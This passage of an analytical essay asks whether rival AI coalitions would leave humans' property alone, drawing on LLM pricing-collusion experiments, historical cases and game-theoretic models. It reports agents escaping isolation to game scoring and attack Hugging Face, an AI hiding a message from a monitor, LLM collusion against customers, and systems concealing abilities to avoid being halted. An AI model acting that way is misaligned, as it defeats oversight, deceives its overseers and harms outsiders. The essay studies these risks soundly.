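Each coalition is consistent, but majorities accept both reasons for protecting the teacher and reject the conclusion. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can avoid such results and also meet a few other reasonable conditions. Groups can still reach decisions by giving up one of those conditions. A court, for example, can vote on each reason and accept whatever follows, or vote on the outcome alone. The theorem shows that no method is ideal, which is much weaker than Song's claim that the factions cannot settle the matter.

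The larger difficulty is that a single faction can take something from humans if no other faction objects enough to stop it. If each of ten factions independently has a 20 percent chance of wanting the teacher's land, the chance that all ten want it is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. Diversity among the factions therefore makes it very likely that one faction will act alone, even though it makes joint action unlikely.

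In one of Song's own examples, AI agents share energy and computing power through agreed queues. A group of them correctly decides that its work is essential to everyone's survival, so it jumps the queue and takes more. Song uses the case to show that the agents have no settled way to decide who may declare an emergency or who should review that decision. But the group already has the resources by the time the agents start arguing. Coalition A could likewise finish its substation while the others debated whether humans count as owners.

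Diversity also makes it more likely that some faction will want to defend the teacher. Song expects some factions to keep humans as judges and founders, some to use human reactions as an unpredictable outside signal, and some to preserve humans for reasons like those for conserving biodiversity, while others find no use for humans. Song writes that humans are safe if the factions that find them useful are strong. Their safety then depends on having powerful allies, which undercuts the claim that disagreement itself protects them. A faction that wanted human judges to settle its disputes would also need only a few, and a retired teacher might not be one of them.

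Song's argument is stronger for the survival of the species than for the protection of anyone's property. If humans live in the territory of all ten factions and no faction can invade another, some humans will survive as long as one faction declines to kill those in its territory. Killing everyone would therefore require nearly all the factions to agree, but A could clear a street in its own territory without that agreement.

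Song also concedes that the factions may not last. Merging two models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or distilling one model into another (training the second to imitate the first) could absorb a rival way of thinking far more easily than conquest, and no human empire had such a method. Song thinks one dominant system becomes more likely when a few companies with overlapping infrastructure develop the most advanced AI, as they do now. A lasting coexistence of many factions is therefore "not the structurally favored regime under the conditions that presently obtain". This is a very large concession, because the paper's title and central claim are that AI systems cannot agree.

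### Language models that set prices

Experiments in which language models run competing firms provide some evidence about whether AI systems cooperate at others' expense. If all the firms keep their prices high, they earn more and their customers pay more. Each firm could make a quick profit by undercutting the rest, so high prices last only if the firms restrain one another. Such a market resembles a pact among powerful actors that harms outsiders, although the customers can refuse to buy.

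Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets of four firms, each run by an AI model. The models were the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Lee told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it the prices from the last 20 rounds, but gave the firms no way to communicate. The experiment compared markets where every firm used the same model with markets that mixed models. It tested 11 combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds.

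The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 2.05. A firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's profit to 0.08. Even so, four Claude firms captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, four Gemini firms captured 72 percent, and four DeepSeek firms captured 24 percent. Four GPT firms captured none, because their prices drifted above the most profitable level and never settled.

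These results suggest that models from different developers are distinct actors, since they opened at different prices and responded differently to rivals. In other respects they can be very alike, as when all five models that Laurito and colleagues tested preferred product descriptions by GPT-4. But the differences between models in Lee's markets did not reliably prevent collusion. Across all the mixed markets together, collusion was not significantly lower than in single-model markets. Only the market with one firm from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT firms were enough to keep any market from settling, while markets containing Gemini tended to be more collusive than expected from the models in them.

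The models were also poor at punishing each other. Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less in the mixed markets than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. So these models could keep up a profitable arrangement without punishing every breach. That counts against premise 4, since B and C would have to punish breaches that did them no direct harm.

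Other experiments point to conditions that matter more than the developer. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) mostly used copies of one open model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied each agent's assigned goal and the information it could see. Two agents told to maximise long-term profit raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 percent when one of the two was told to aim mainly for immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less information about past prices than the other.

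The number of agents also made a large difference. Three patient agents raised prices by 36 percent, four by 11 percent and five by 3 percent. But a large gap in size did little to help customers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices rose by 21 percent, almost as much as with two equal models.

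AI coalitions would probably be patient and well informed, and there might be only a few of them. These agents colluded most under those conditions. But the high figure for three agents is weak evidence about AI coalitions, because a price is a single number that everyone can see and copy, while A, B and C would have to agree on who gets which land, companies and pension funds.

Two further experiments included models from different developers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language models, in a market for 30 rounds. Groups of sellers that mixed GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not always collude less than groups using one model. As Lee recounts, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found similar results when they paired models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as competing producers. Telling the models that collusion was forbidden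 did not reduce it, but an outside system that enforced the ban did, which fits Madison's view that written limits on power are not enough by themselves.

We have less evidence about which partners AI systems choose. Lee mentions one experiment, by Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in which language models forming networks preferred to link to models like themselves. If more capable systems had the same preference, they might form a few large blocs instead of one. However, none of these experiments let agents form alliances against each other or seize anything, and the models tested are weaker than the best now available.

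### The July 2026 incident

Outside these simulated markets, a very large group of AI agents cooperated in July 2026 though no one had asked them to. OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many found a way to communicate, and some then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research examine the records on its premises over six days.

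METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unknowingly received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have grown out of their efforts to learn how the automated scoring worked.

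The agents divided up the work and developed ways to claim, pause or veto parts of it. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. Their coordination was imperfect and sometimes broke down into conflict. METR's report describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but this did not stop the others.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale against the wishes of the people running them, but weak evidence that rival agents would do so. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another. They faced similar tasks and shared an interest in fooling the same scoring system. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behavior. Compared with the example of A, B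 and C, most of the agents were more like parts of one coalition than members of three.

METR notes that similar improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. That would show that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models, but cooperation among one company's agents is different from cooperation between agents of different companies. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warns that those agents probably made errors that nobody caught.

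The incident bears more directly on Drexler's argument, because he counts restricted communication and a large number of actors among the things that make collusion harder. OpenAI intended to restrict communication, but its agents found a channel. Their large number did not stop them either, because the attack could succeed without all of them taking part. The incident does not refute Drexler, who recommends that designers use diverse systems with opposed objectives and restrict their communication carefully. But it shows that developers can fail to isolate AI agents even when they intend to.

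### Cooperation good enough to enforce a rule

The proposal requires the coalitions to cooperate in protecting humans but fail to cooperate against them. If A takes the teacher's house, B and C must notice, agree that it was a breach and share the burden of punishing A. The same abilities could help all three agree to divide what humans own without upsetting the balance among themselves. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a version of this worry, in which AI systems might deal with one another voluntarily, under checks and balances, and yet treat humans as "an unchecked government that has little need for humans" would. It adds that the US Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

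Enforcing the rule may even be harder than dividing human property, because punishing A would leave B and C worse off, while all three would gain immediately from a division. So if the coalitions gradually became better at cooperating, they might learn to divide the property before they could reliably defend it.

The best reply is that an existing rule can be much simpler than a new bargain. All three coalitions could follow the rule "leave registered owners alone" without further discussion. To replace it, they would have to negotiate how to divide farmland, electricity shares and pension funds. Rivals that could follow a simple rule but struggled to agree on complicated bargains might leave humans alone for a long time, as countries often keep an old border because they cannot agree on a new one.

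That protection would last only while bargaining remained difficult. If A, B and C could read each other's intentions, or build a successor that all of them trusted, they could easily compare and divide human property. They would also be better able to enforce a rule protecting it, but dividing the property would now be a workable alternative to keeping the rule.

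## Could humans lose what they hold without any rule being broken?

If A, B and C find it too hard to negotiate how to divide human property, they could still replace the rule that protects it with another simple rule. Suppose their pact says that nobody may take land from a registered owner. The three then agree to tax all land at 5 percent of its value each year. The tax law does not mention humans, and nobody has to bargain over who gets which house. The coalitions' own land earns 12 percent a year, so they can easily pay. The teacher's house is worth 400,000 but earns nothing, so the tax of 20,000 takes two-thirds of her pension. When she falls behind, the tax office auctions the house and A buys it.

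Under premise 4, B and C punish a coalition that breaks the rules at a human's expense, but A has broken no rules. If the teacher refuses to move out, she is breaking the law, and B and C now have the same reason to defend A's title as they had for defending hers.

Premise 5 is that the rules stay the same over time. A balance of power makes them somewhat stable, because if every change needs the consent of all three coalitions, each can block a law that would harm it. But none of them has the same reason to block a law that harms only humans. Even a small yearly risk of such a law adds up. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a revision permanently ends the teacher's protection, the protection has about a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

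### Proving that you own it

Governments can also change what counts as ownership. When the United States took California from Mexico in 1848, it promised by treaty to respect the property of Mexicans there. In 1851 Congress required everyone who claimed land under a Spanish or Mexican grant to prove the claim before a commission. Landowners brought 813 claims, and the commission and the courts eventually confirmed about three-quarters of them. But the process took 17 years on average, and by then many owners whose claims were confirmed had lost their land to squatters, or had sold or mortgaged it to pay lawyers, lenders and taxes.

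The coalitions could do something similar with a rule that treats every owner alike. They might require owners to answer any challenge to their title within one second, which an AI system could do but the teacher could not. Such a rule would be impersonal in Wallis's sense but would still remove nearly all human owners from the register.

### Signing it away

The teacher could also lose everything she owns by signing it away, and an AI system far more capable than she is could probably get her to do so in a form that courts would enforce. Courts can cancel a contract obtained by fraud, but a contract can be accurate in every sentence and still be a terrible deal for someone who can't work out its consequences.

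She could hire an AI system to negotiate for her, though a weaker one might serve her badly without her knowing. In *Project Deal*, an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for employees in the company's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out.

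This was a friendly market with very little at stake, so it is better evidence about whether people notice a bad deal than about how much they could lose. But small losses compound. Someone who loses 2 percent of her wealth in each deal has less than half of it left after 35 deals. The teacher can't refuse every deal, because she needs electricity, medical care and somebody to manage her pension.

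A law can protect people from bad deals by forbidding them to sell, but lawmakers can lift the ban. When the United States divided tribal land into individual plots under an act of 1887, it generally barred the Native American owners from selling for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let officials end the restriction early for owners they judged competent, and many of those owners soon lost their land through sales, debts or unpaid taxes.

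### Being outbid

Humans could keep all their property and still become unable to afford to live. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. Prices of necessities could then rise beyond people's means even while the economy as a whole boomed. Producers might also stop making goods for humans because other customers paid more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise expects that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet might come into conflict over scarce resources, unless the AI economy operated entirely in space.

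The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the main cause was the high price of rice rather than an exceptional shortage of food. Wartime spending had pushed the price far above what rural labourers could afford, and the law protected the merchants' rice from people who could not buy it. Other scholars think Sen underestimated the crop failure, but few doubt that high prices determined who starved.

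If A, B and C compete for land and prices rise, the teacher's house becomes more valuable, and her shares in the electricity company probably do too, but her pension loses value if it pays a fixed sum. Renters on fixed incomes would therefore suffer first, and the teacher might do well for a long time. Property tax could still force her out of her house. At a rate of 1 percent, she owes 4,000 a year on a house worth 400,000. If the coalitions' bidding raises its value to 4 million, she owes 40,000, more than her pension of 30,000. She could sell and be rich, but she would then have to buy shelter, food and power in competition with the same bidders.

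### Governments that no longer need people

All these possibilities depend on who makes the rules. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI system having to seize power. They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff the courts. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats everyone may face a revolt. If AI systems do this work, the government no longer needs people's cooperation, even if it still holds elections.

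The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can pay less attention to their citizens. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes, at least while citizens still run the government.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that the state, the economy and culture would check one another. They reply that these systems influence each other in ways that have nothing inherently to do with human welfare, and the same reply applies to A, B and C. A state can regulate a harmful industry, but an industry can also buy influence over the state, as tobacco companies did for decades. Using one system to correct another may also just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income,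 people stop depending on employers and start depending on a government that doesn't depend on them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that a legal scheme for AI agents would not hasten human disempowerment, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This may well be true for some time, but it does not help the teacher, who lives in a world where humans have already lost that power.

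### AI systems that obey the law

One response is to build AI systems that won't break the law even when they could get away with it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast such systems with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when disobeying would hurt the person they serve, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A law-following AI would be loyal to its user but refuse illegal orders, because its designers had built it to treat the law as binding.

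O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for law-following AI when they discuss systems that do government work. In one example, an AI system running a prison punishes an inmate by tricking the staff into withholding his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden, but he can't sue the AI system, and the state is immune. They therefore want governments to test whether an AI agent follows the law before giving it such a job. They also suggest using agents that deal only with other agents that can show they follow the law, and voiding official acts by untested agents. Someone drawn into a bad contract by an AI henchman could cancel it, though this helps only people who realise that they got a bad deal.

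If it worked, this would protect the teacher from outright theft better than premise 4 does. B and C would not have to punish A, because A's machines would refuse to clear her house illegally. But humans would have had to make A law-following while they still could, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods give no strong guarantee of this.

*Law-Following AI* acknowledges other limits. It doesn't claim that AI systems should obey every law, and it leaves open which laws matter most and how strictly a system should follow them. It expects that law-following systems would have strong incentives to find and exploit loopholes before lawmakers could close them. If one judge could change how every such system interpreted the law, that judge would have enormous power, and any mistake would spread to all of them. In an autocracy, AI systems that rigorously enforced the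 law could be tools of repression. The paper calls this "rule by law" and contrasts it with the rule of law that such systems would support under an elected government.

This last limit matters most for premise 5. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by AI companies because elected legislatures make the law and independent courts interpret it. They also expect AI agents to keep track of changes in the law. In the teacher's world, however, A, B and C make the law. An AI system's obedience protects an entitlement only as long as the law still contains it. A system that always followed the law would refuse to take her house on Monday, but would help to evict her on Tuesday if a valid tax law had come into force overnight.

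The problem could begin well before humans lost power. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it. He calls it "dizzyingly circular" to steer AI agents with rules that AI agents have made. Corporations are a precedent, since the law created them and they later shaped it, sometimes to antisocial ends. Kolt calls the risk to humans "legal disempowerment".

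Designers might instead try to make AI systems follow the purpose of a law rather than its wording. A system that understood property law as a way to keep people secure in their homes might refuse to apply a tax designed to remove them. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that following the spirit of the law requires so much judgment about its purpose that designing a system to do so amounts in practice to giving it values. The teacher would then be relying on the system's goodwill.

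### Black voters after Reconstruction

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, bars states from denying citizens the vote because of race. It has never been repealed or amended, yet by the early 1900s most Black men in the South could not vote.

The Republican Party had good reasons to uphold the amendment at first. Some Republicans believed in equal rights, but the party also needed the votes. Abolition had ended the three-fifths clause, so the Southern states would gain seats in Congress by counting freed people in full. If only white men voted there, the Democrats would be stronger than before the war. Ulysses Grant won the popular vote in 1868 by about 300,000, with the support of several hundred thousand Black voters. When the Ku Klux Klan attacked Black voters and Republican officials, Congress passed laws against it, and federal soldiers and prosecutors largely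 broke it up in the early 1870s.

Those reasons then weakened. After a financial crisis in 1873, many Northern voters lost patience with spending money and soldiers on the South, and the Democrats won the House of Representatives in 1874. In 1876 the Supreme Court made it harder to prosecute people who attacked Black citizens. By then, armed white groups had helped drive Republicans from power in most Southern states.

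The presidential election of 1876 left 20 electoral votes in dispute, all but one from Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, needed only one to win. A commission voted eight to seven, along party lines, to give all 20 to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. Some Democrats in the House tried to delay the count, but enough Southern Democrats let it finish after Hayes's allies assured them that he would stop using troops to support the last Republican governments in the South. In April 1877, he ordered the soldiers guarding the statehouses in South Carolina and Louisiana back to their barracks, and both governments collapsed. Historians disagree about how much the bargain mattered, since President Grant had already been withdrawing support from these governments. The two parties settled a dangerous dispute peacefully, but much of the harm fell on Black Southerners.

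Democratic leaders in both states had promised to respect Black citizens' rights, and many Black men kept voting through the 1880s despite fraud and violence. White factions sometimes competed for their support. In Virginia, an alliance of Black Republicans and dissident white Democrats governed for several years, abolished the poll tax and spent more on schools.

In 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, 155 to 149. Republican leaders in the Senate delayed it to pass a tariff first, and several western Republicans, who cared more about silver money, then joined the Democrats to set it aside. The party was also finding that it could win outside the South. The six western states that joined the Union in 1889 and 1890 mostly elected Republican senators. From 1897 to 1911, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress with hardly any Southern seats,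 but they did not restore the election laws that Democrats had repealed in 1894.

Southern states were by then rewriting their rules. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a poll tax and to either read a section of the constitution or explain it when an official read it aloud. These requirements did not mention race, and white officials judged the explanations. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1898. Louisiana adopted similar ones that year, and the number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

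White factions that had once wanted Black votes now agreed to do without them, which meant that none had to fear its rivals would use them. Tom Watson, a leader of the Populist party of discontented farmers, had appealed to Black farmers in Georgia in 1892. In 1906 he backed a Democratic candidate for governor who promised to take away their vote.

Jackson Giles, a Black man from Montgomery, Alabama, who had voted for many years, asked the Supreme Court to make officials register him. The Court refused in 1903. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if white Alabamians were conspiring to keep Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". Help would have to come from the people of Alabama or the political branches of the federal government, and neither wanted to help him then.

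People did break rules here, because the killings and stolen elections were crimes, and later laws made permanent what violence had begun. Unlike the teacher, Black Southerners also had votes and labour that others wanted. Their position in national politics became more like hers once the Republicans could win without them. The two parties remained fierce rivals, but neither still had enough to gain from enforcing the amendment.

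The text did prove worth keeping. Millions of Black Americans moved to northern and western cities, where both parties wanted their votes, and a mass movement in the South made disfranchisement very hard for politicians to keep ignoring. Congress finally enforced the amendment effectively with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from under 7 percent to about 60 percent within roughly two years. A clause protecting human property might also be ignored for generations and then be enforced again, but probably only if humans again had something that one of the coalitions wanted.

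## Can the order be arranged so that taking from humans upsets the balance?

For now, humans own nearly everything and build the AI systems. They could use that position to set up an order in which A, B and C would each lose something by robbing the teacher or letting another coalition rob her.

### Rulers who needed money or support

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall argues that limits on AI power have to be self-enforcing. He finds Anthropic's "constitution", which sets out how its Claude models should behave, thoughtful, but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will. He compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, who favoured religious tolerance and opposed torture but left no structure that bound his successors. Hall thinks a real constitution divides power, makes compliance worthwhile for the powerful,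 and outlasts the people who wrote it.

Hall's successful examples are the Roman Republic, England after 1688 and the United States. In Rome, the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others. In England, the Crown had often broken the terms of its loans, but after 1688 it needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms. The American founders likewise tried to make officials worse off if they abused their power.

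All three arrangements depended on rulers needing other people. The Greek historian Polybius, whom Hall cites on Rome, wrote that a consul on campaign relied on the senate for his soldiers' grain, clothing and pay. English monarchs needed Parliament's money, and Parliament had just helped to replace a king. An American president needs money from Congress and the support of voters to win office. None of these cases shows that limits can hold against a ruler who needs nothing from anyone.

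Coalition A needs nothing from the teacher, but it may need trade, insurance or peace from B and C. So a designer would try to tie the teacher's claims to something the coalitions need from one another.

Giving each coalition a veto over changes to the law would not be enough, because none of them would need to block a law that harmed only humans. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the same rule works very differently when the sovereign can easily revise it. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, added that whether extra vetoes make a government's promises more credible depends on the interests of the parties involved. If landowners control both houses of a parliament and a tax on land pays the interest on the public debt, the second house gives lenders no extra security, because its members would also gain from a default.

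### Claims that humans can resell

Robin Hanson, who wants humans and AI systems to live under the same law, points out in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that a society could rob its retirees, but its members would first have to agree to do it, which is worth the effort only if the retirees own enough. A group with many ties to the rest of society would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest robbing somebody else. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that breaking them would threaten the many other arrangements that rest on contracts.

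A shared register of owners does little to protect humans if it records which owners are human, because the coalitions could find them all with one search. After the United States entered the First World War, its government seized much of the property that German companies had owned under American law, and in 1918 it auctioned Bayer's American business. American owners had little reason to fear that they would be next, even though their property was listed in the same registers and subject to the same courts.

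Claims held by humans would be harder to single out if humans could easily resell them. Economists have studied this in government debt, where foreign lenders have no vote and seem easy to cheat. *Rethinking the Effects of Financial Globalization* notes that governments find it difficult to discriminate against foreign bondholders, because they can sell their bonds to residents. *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* models a market in which foreigners sell their bonds to residents before the government has to pay. If default carries even a tiny penalty, the only equilibrium is one in which these sales happen and the risk of default no longer reduces lending.

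Suppose the teacher holds a bond on which A owes 100, and A announces that it will pay only AI holders. An AI system could buy the bond from her for 90 and collect 100. If several buyers compete, she will get close to 100. A saves nothing by excluding humans, so it might as well pay them.

This is byproduct protection in the full sense, because the buyers want only a profit and the teacher needs no strength of her own. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether the factors that keep law stable today are common to all agents or come from human values such as empathy. The wish to buy cheaply is clearly common to all agents. But A could defeat the scheme by paying only AI systems that held the bond the day before its announcement. The three coalitions could also agree not to buy from humans. Resale also protects only the money value of a claim, so it would not help the teacher stay in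 her house or keep her safe from violence.

The record of government defaults also suggests that humans would be safer holding exactly the same bonds and shares as AI systems, because a special series of bonds for humans would be an easy target. *Selective Sovereign Defaults* (Erce and Mallucci, 2018) separated defaults on debt under domestic law from those on debt under foreign law, and found that governments usually default selectively. Mallucci (2024) reported that 70 percent of default episodes affected only the domestic market or only the external one. These findings concern kinds of debt rather than the nationality of each holder, so they don't refute the argument about resale.

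A designer could also write a contract with a clause that cancels every claim if any one is cancelled. Suppose humans own 10 of a fund worth 100, and coalitions A, B and C own 30 each. If A cancels the human share, A loses its own 30, but so do B and C, who would much rather waive the clause. The threat works only if they can't waive it, so either someone else must run the fund or a machine must carry out the clause automatically.

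Shared courts could disappear too. According to the University of Oxford's description of a 2024 lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, humans value general rules partly because they have limited information, are prone to favouritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. If the coalitions could settle disputes case by case, they might stop using general property law, and robbing the teacher would then cast no doubt on their own property titles.

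### Assets that no rival can let another take

Humans could try to own things that would give a decisive advantage to a coalition that seized them. Suppose A, B and C hold 36, 33 and 31 units of strength, and humans own power stations worth another 30. If A seized all the stations, it would have 66 units against 64 for B and C together. B and C would have to prevent this, even if they didn't care about the owners.

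The 30 units matter less as the coalitions grow. If all three doubled in strength, A would need more than 56 extra units to outweigh the other two. To keep the arrangement working, the human fund would have to grow as fast as the coalitions, probably under AI managers who might prefer to own it themselves.

The arrangement fails if the AI systems take from humans together and divide the gains, even if the fund keeps pace. If A takes 10.8 units, B 9.9 and C 9.3, each becomes 30 percent stronger and their relative positions stay the same.

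A neutral strip of land between their forces is harder to divide, since splitting it would bring the armies closer together. But rivals can preserve the strip without letting its owners use it. After the Korean armistice in 1953, the two sides kept a zone about four kilometres wide between their armies and allowed civilians to live in only two villages there. The zone still separates the armies, but most of the families who had farmed it could not go back. A, B and C could similarly agree to keep weapons off the teacher's land, and then make her leave it.

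Placing assets carefully can therefore produce byproduct protection against a single robber, but not against all three coalitions acting together. If the human owners could switch the power stations off, they would also have leverage.

### Humans as referees

The coalitions might instead need a neutral party to break ties or certify that each was keeping its promises. Song expects some AI factions to want humans to make final decisions. Humans might suit this role because they would be too weak to take over and, unlike an AI referee, could not be a disguised copy of a rival.

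Medieval Genoa shows how such a role can work. From the 1190s, its feuding clans accepted a podestà, an outsider who brought his own soldiers, governed the city for a year and then left. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that this force was large enough to decide a fight between the clans but too small to rule Genoa. A human referee with no force of its own could not decide a fight between AI systems in this way.

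A referee's usefulness also protects the referee more than it protects other people. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks set up in Switzerland in 1930, kept dealing with both sides during the Second World War and survived it. But in March 1939, after German troops had occupied Prague, Czechoslovakia lost about 23 tonnes of gold when the bank carried out an order to transfer it to an account for Germany's central bank. The order was formally valid because the directors of the Czechoslovak national bank had signed it, though under German pressure.

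The coalitions would probably need only a few human referees, and many people could do the work, so by Mohseni's result about competing suppliers, people would gain nothing from the job. For the role to benefit the teacher, humans would have to hold it jointly and agree to refuse it unless the coalitions respected everyone's property. They would lose that leverage if the coalitions found a substitute, such as a coin toss, which can break a tie as fairly as a person can. Mohseni gives a biological example of what may follow: the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, a part that nearly all complex cells have, after it acquired another way to do the essential work.

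### Monitors from outside

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, which would remove the tipping point in the earlier example. If all the monitors came from outside, the expected penalty would stay at 10 percent however common misaligned systems became, which is more than the 5 percent those systems gain by leaving humans nothing. If only half came from outside, the penalty would fall toward 5 percent as misaligned systems spread, barely enough to deter them.

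Humans can supply outside monitors today. Hall suggests that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven people whose only task would be to prevent a dictatorship by the company, a government or an AI. The board would have access to safety tests and internal deliberations, and either a board vote or an employee petition could delay a model's release by 90 days for independent review. Such a board could restrain a company because human courts would enforce the contract behind it. In the teacher's world, the board could still raise an alarm, but this would help only if B and C wanted to act on it.

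Designers might build AI monitors for that world that differ in design from the systems they watch and cannot gain resources by cheating. The monitors would also have to understand what they saw. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to disclose, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked whether to invest, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system worked out what it meant. A monitor that missed messages like this could fail to notice A and B planning a joint seizure.

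Good monitors make B and C more likely to learn that A has stolen from humans, but don't give B and C a reason to punish A. If B and C already have a selfish reason to do so, monitors strengthen byproduct protection. If the monitors themselves punish A because their designers built them to protect humans, the arrangement depends on the monitors' alignment.

### AI systems that want less or care a little

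Designers could also try to give several coalitions limited wants, since a single such coalition might still have to grow to defend itself against insatiable rivals. If all three coalitions had limited wants and could verify this about one another, none would need to expand for defence. But one new system with unlimited wants could restart the race, so the three would have to watch for newcomers.

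Limited wants might also leave humans without any say over the AI systems. Mohseni considers humans who value the power to correct an AI as well as what they consume. If *c* is the weight they place on that power, *r* is the chance that they would use it to change the AI, and *g* is how fully the AI achieves its own goal, from 0 to 1, the AI must care about humans with a weight of at least

*rg* / (*rg* + *c*).

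With *c* at 0.5 and *g* at 1, the AI needs a weight of 0.5 if humans would correct it half the time, and about 0.67 if they would always correct it. The AI must care more when oversight is better, because it gives up more by accepting correction.

Some care for humans would protect them better if a balance of power already gave AIs most of the incentive to defend them. Suppose B and C would each lose 2 units by punishing A for robbing the teacher, and each values preserving their pact at 1.5. Neither would act out of self-interest alone, since each would lose half a unit overall. If each also valued her safety at 0.6, both would act. This requires much less care for humans than a single AI with unlimited wants would need to leave them a share of everything it could use.

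Building care for humans into several coalitions also protects against mistakes in the design process. Any two of the three coalitions can outweigh the third, so it may be enough for two to care about humans. If designers use one method for all three and it has a 70 percent chance of working, humans have a 70 percent chance of being safe. If they use three unrelated, equally reliable methods, at least two will work about 78 percent of the time. The advantage disappears if the methods tend to fail together.

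An AI can also care about the wrong thing. One trained to please people might care about their approval ratings rather than their lives. In Mohseni's model, an AI that puts a weight of 0.9 on a measure with a fidelity of 0.1 to human welfare behaves like one that puts a weight of about 0.47 on welfare itself. Getting AIs to care about human welfare is a matter of alignment, though the balance of power could reduce how much alignment humans need.

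### Promises made before the balance shifts

Nearly all of these arrangements require humans to set terms while they still have something to bargain with. Mohseni shows why waiting is dangerous. Suppose the economy yields 100 a year, with 60 going to humans and 40 to AI systems, and more capable AI could raise the total to 1,000. If humans then got 100 and AI systems got 900, both would be better off. But once the AI systems no longer need humans, they can offer humans only 20. Humans who foresee this will halt development, if they still can, and keep their 60.

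Halting leaves both sides worse off than the division into 100 and 900. AI systems could persuade humans to continue by binding themselves in advance to give humans anything above 60. A non-binding promise is not enough, because a party that is growing stronger can later demand new terms. Sufficient alignment would make a binding promise unnecessary, but in Mohseni's worked example it has to be nearly complete. Moderate alignment makes humans halt more often in that example, because it improves their present terms and so gives them more to lose.

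Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition to more capable, independent AI. He also wants humans to keep their ability to penalise AI systems, and to track how far those systems still depend on human labour, chips and power. He adds that control over computing gives leverage to the people who have it, and they may not use it for everyone else's benefit.

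A rule that halts any very capable AI could make it harder to know when to act. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to an AI system and tests catch concealment 30 percent of the time. The system will hide its abilities if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 70. Mohseni finds that all highly capable systems will do this if such systems are not too common. An aligned system would have the same incentive if it valued continuing to run, so concealment would not prove that a system was hostile.

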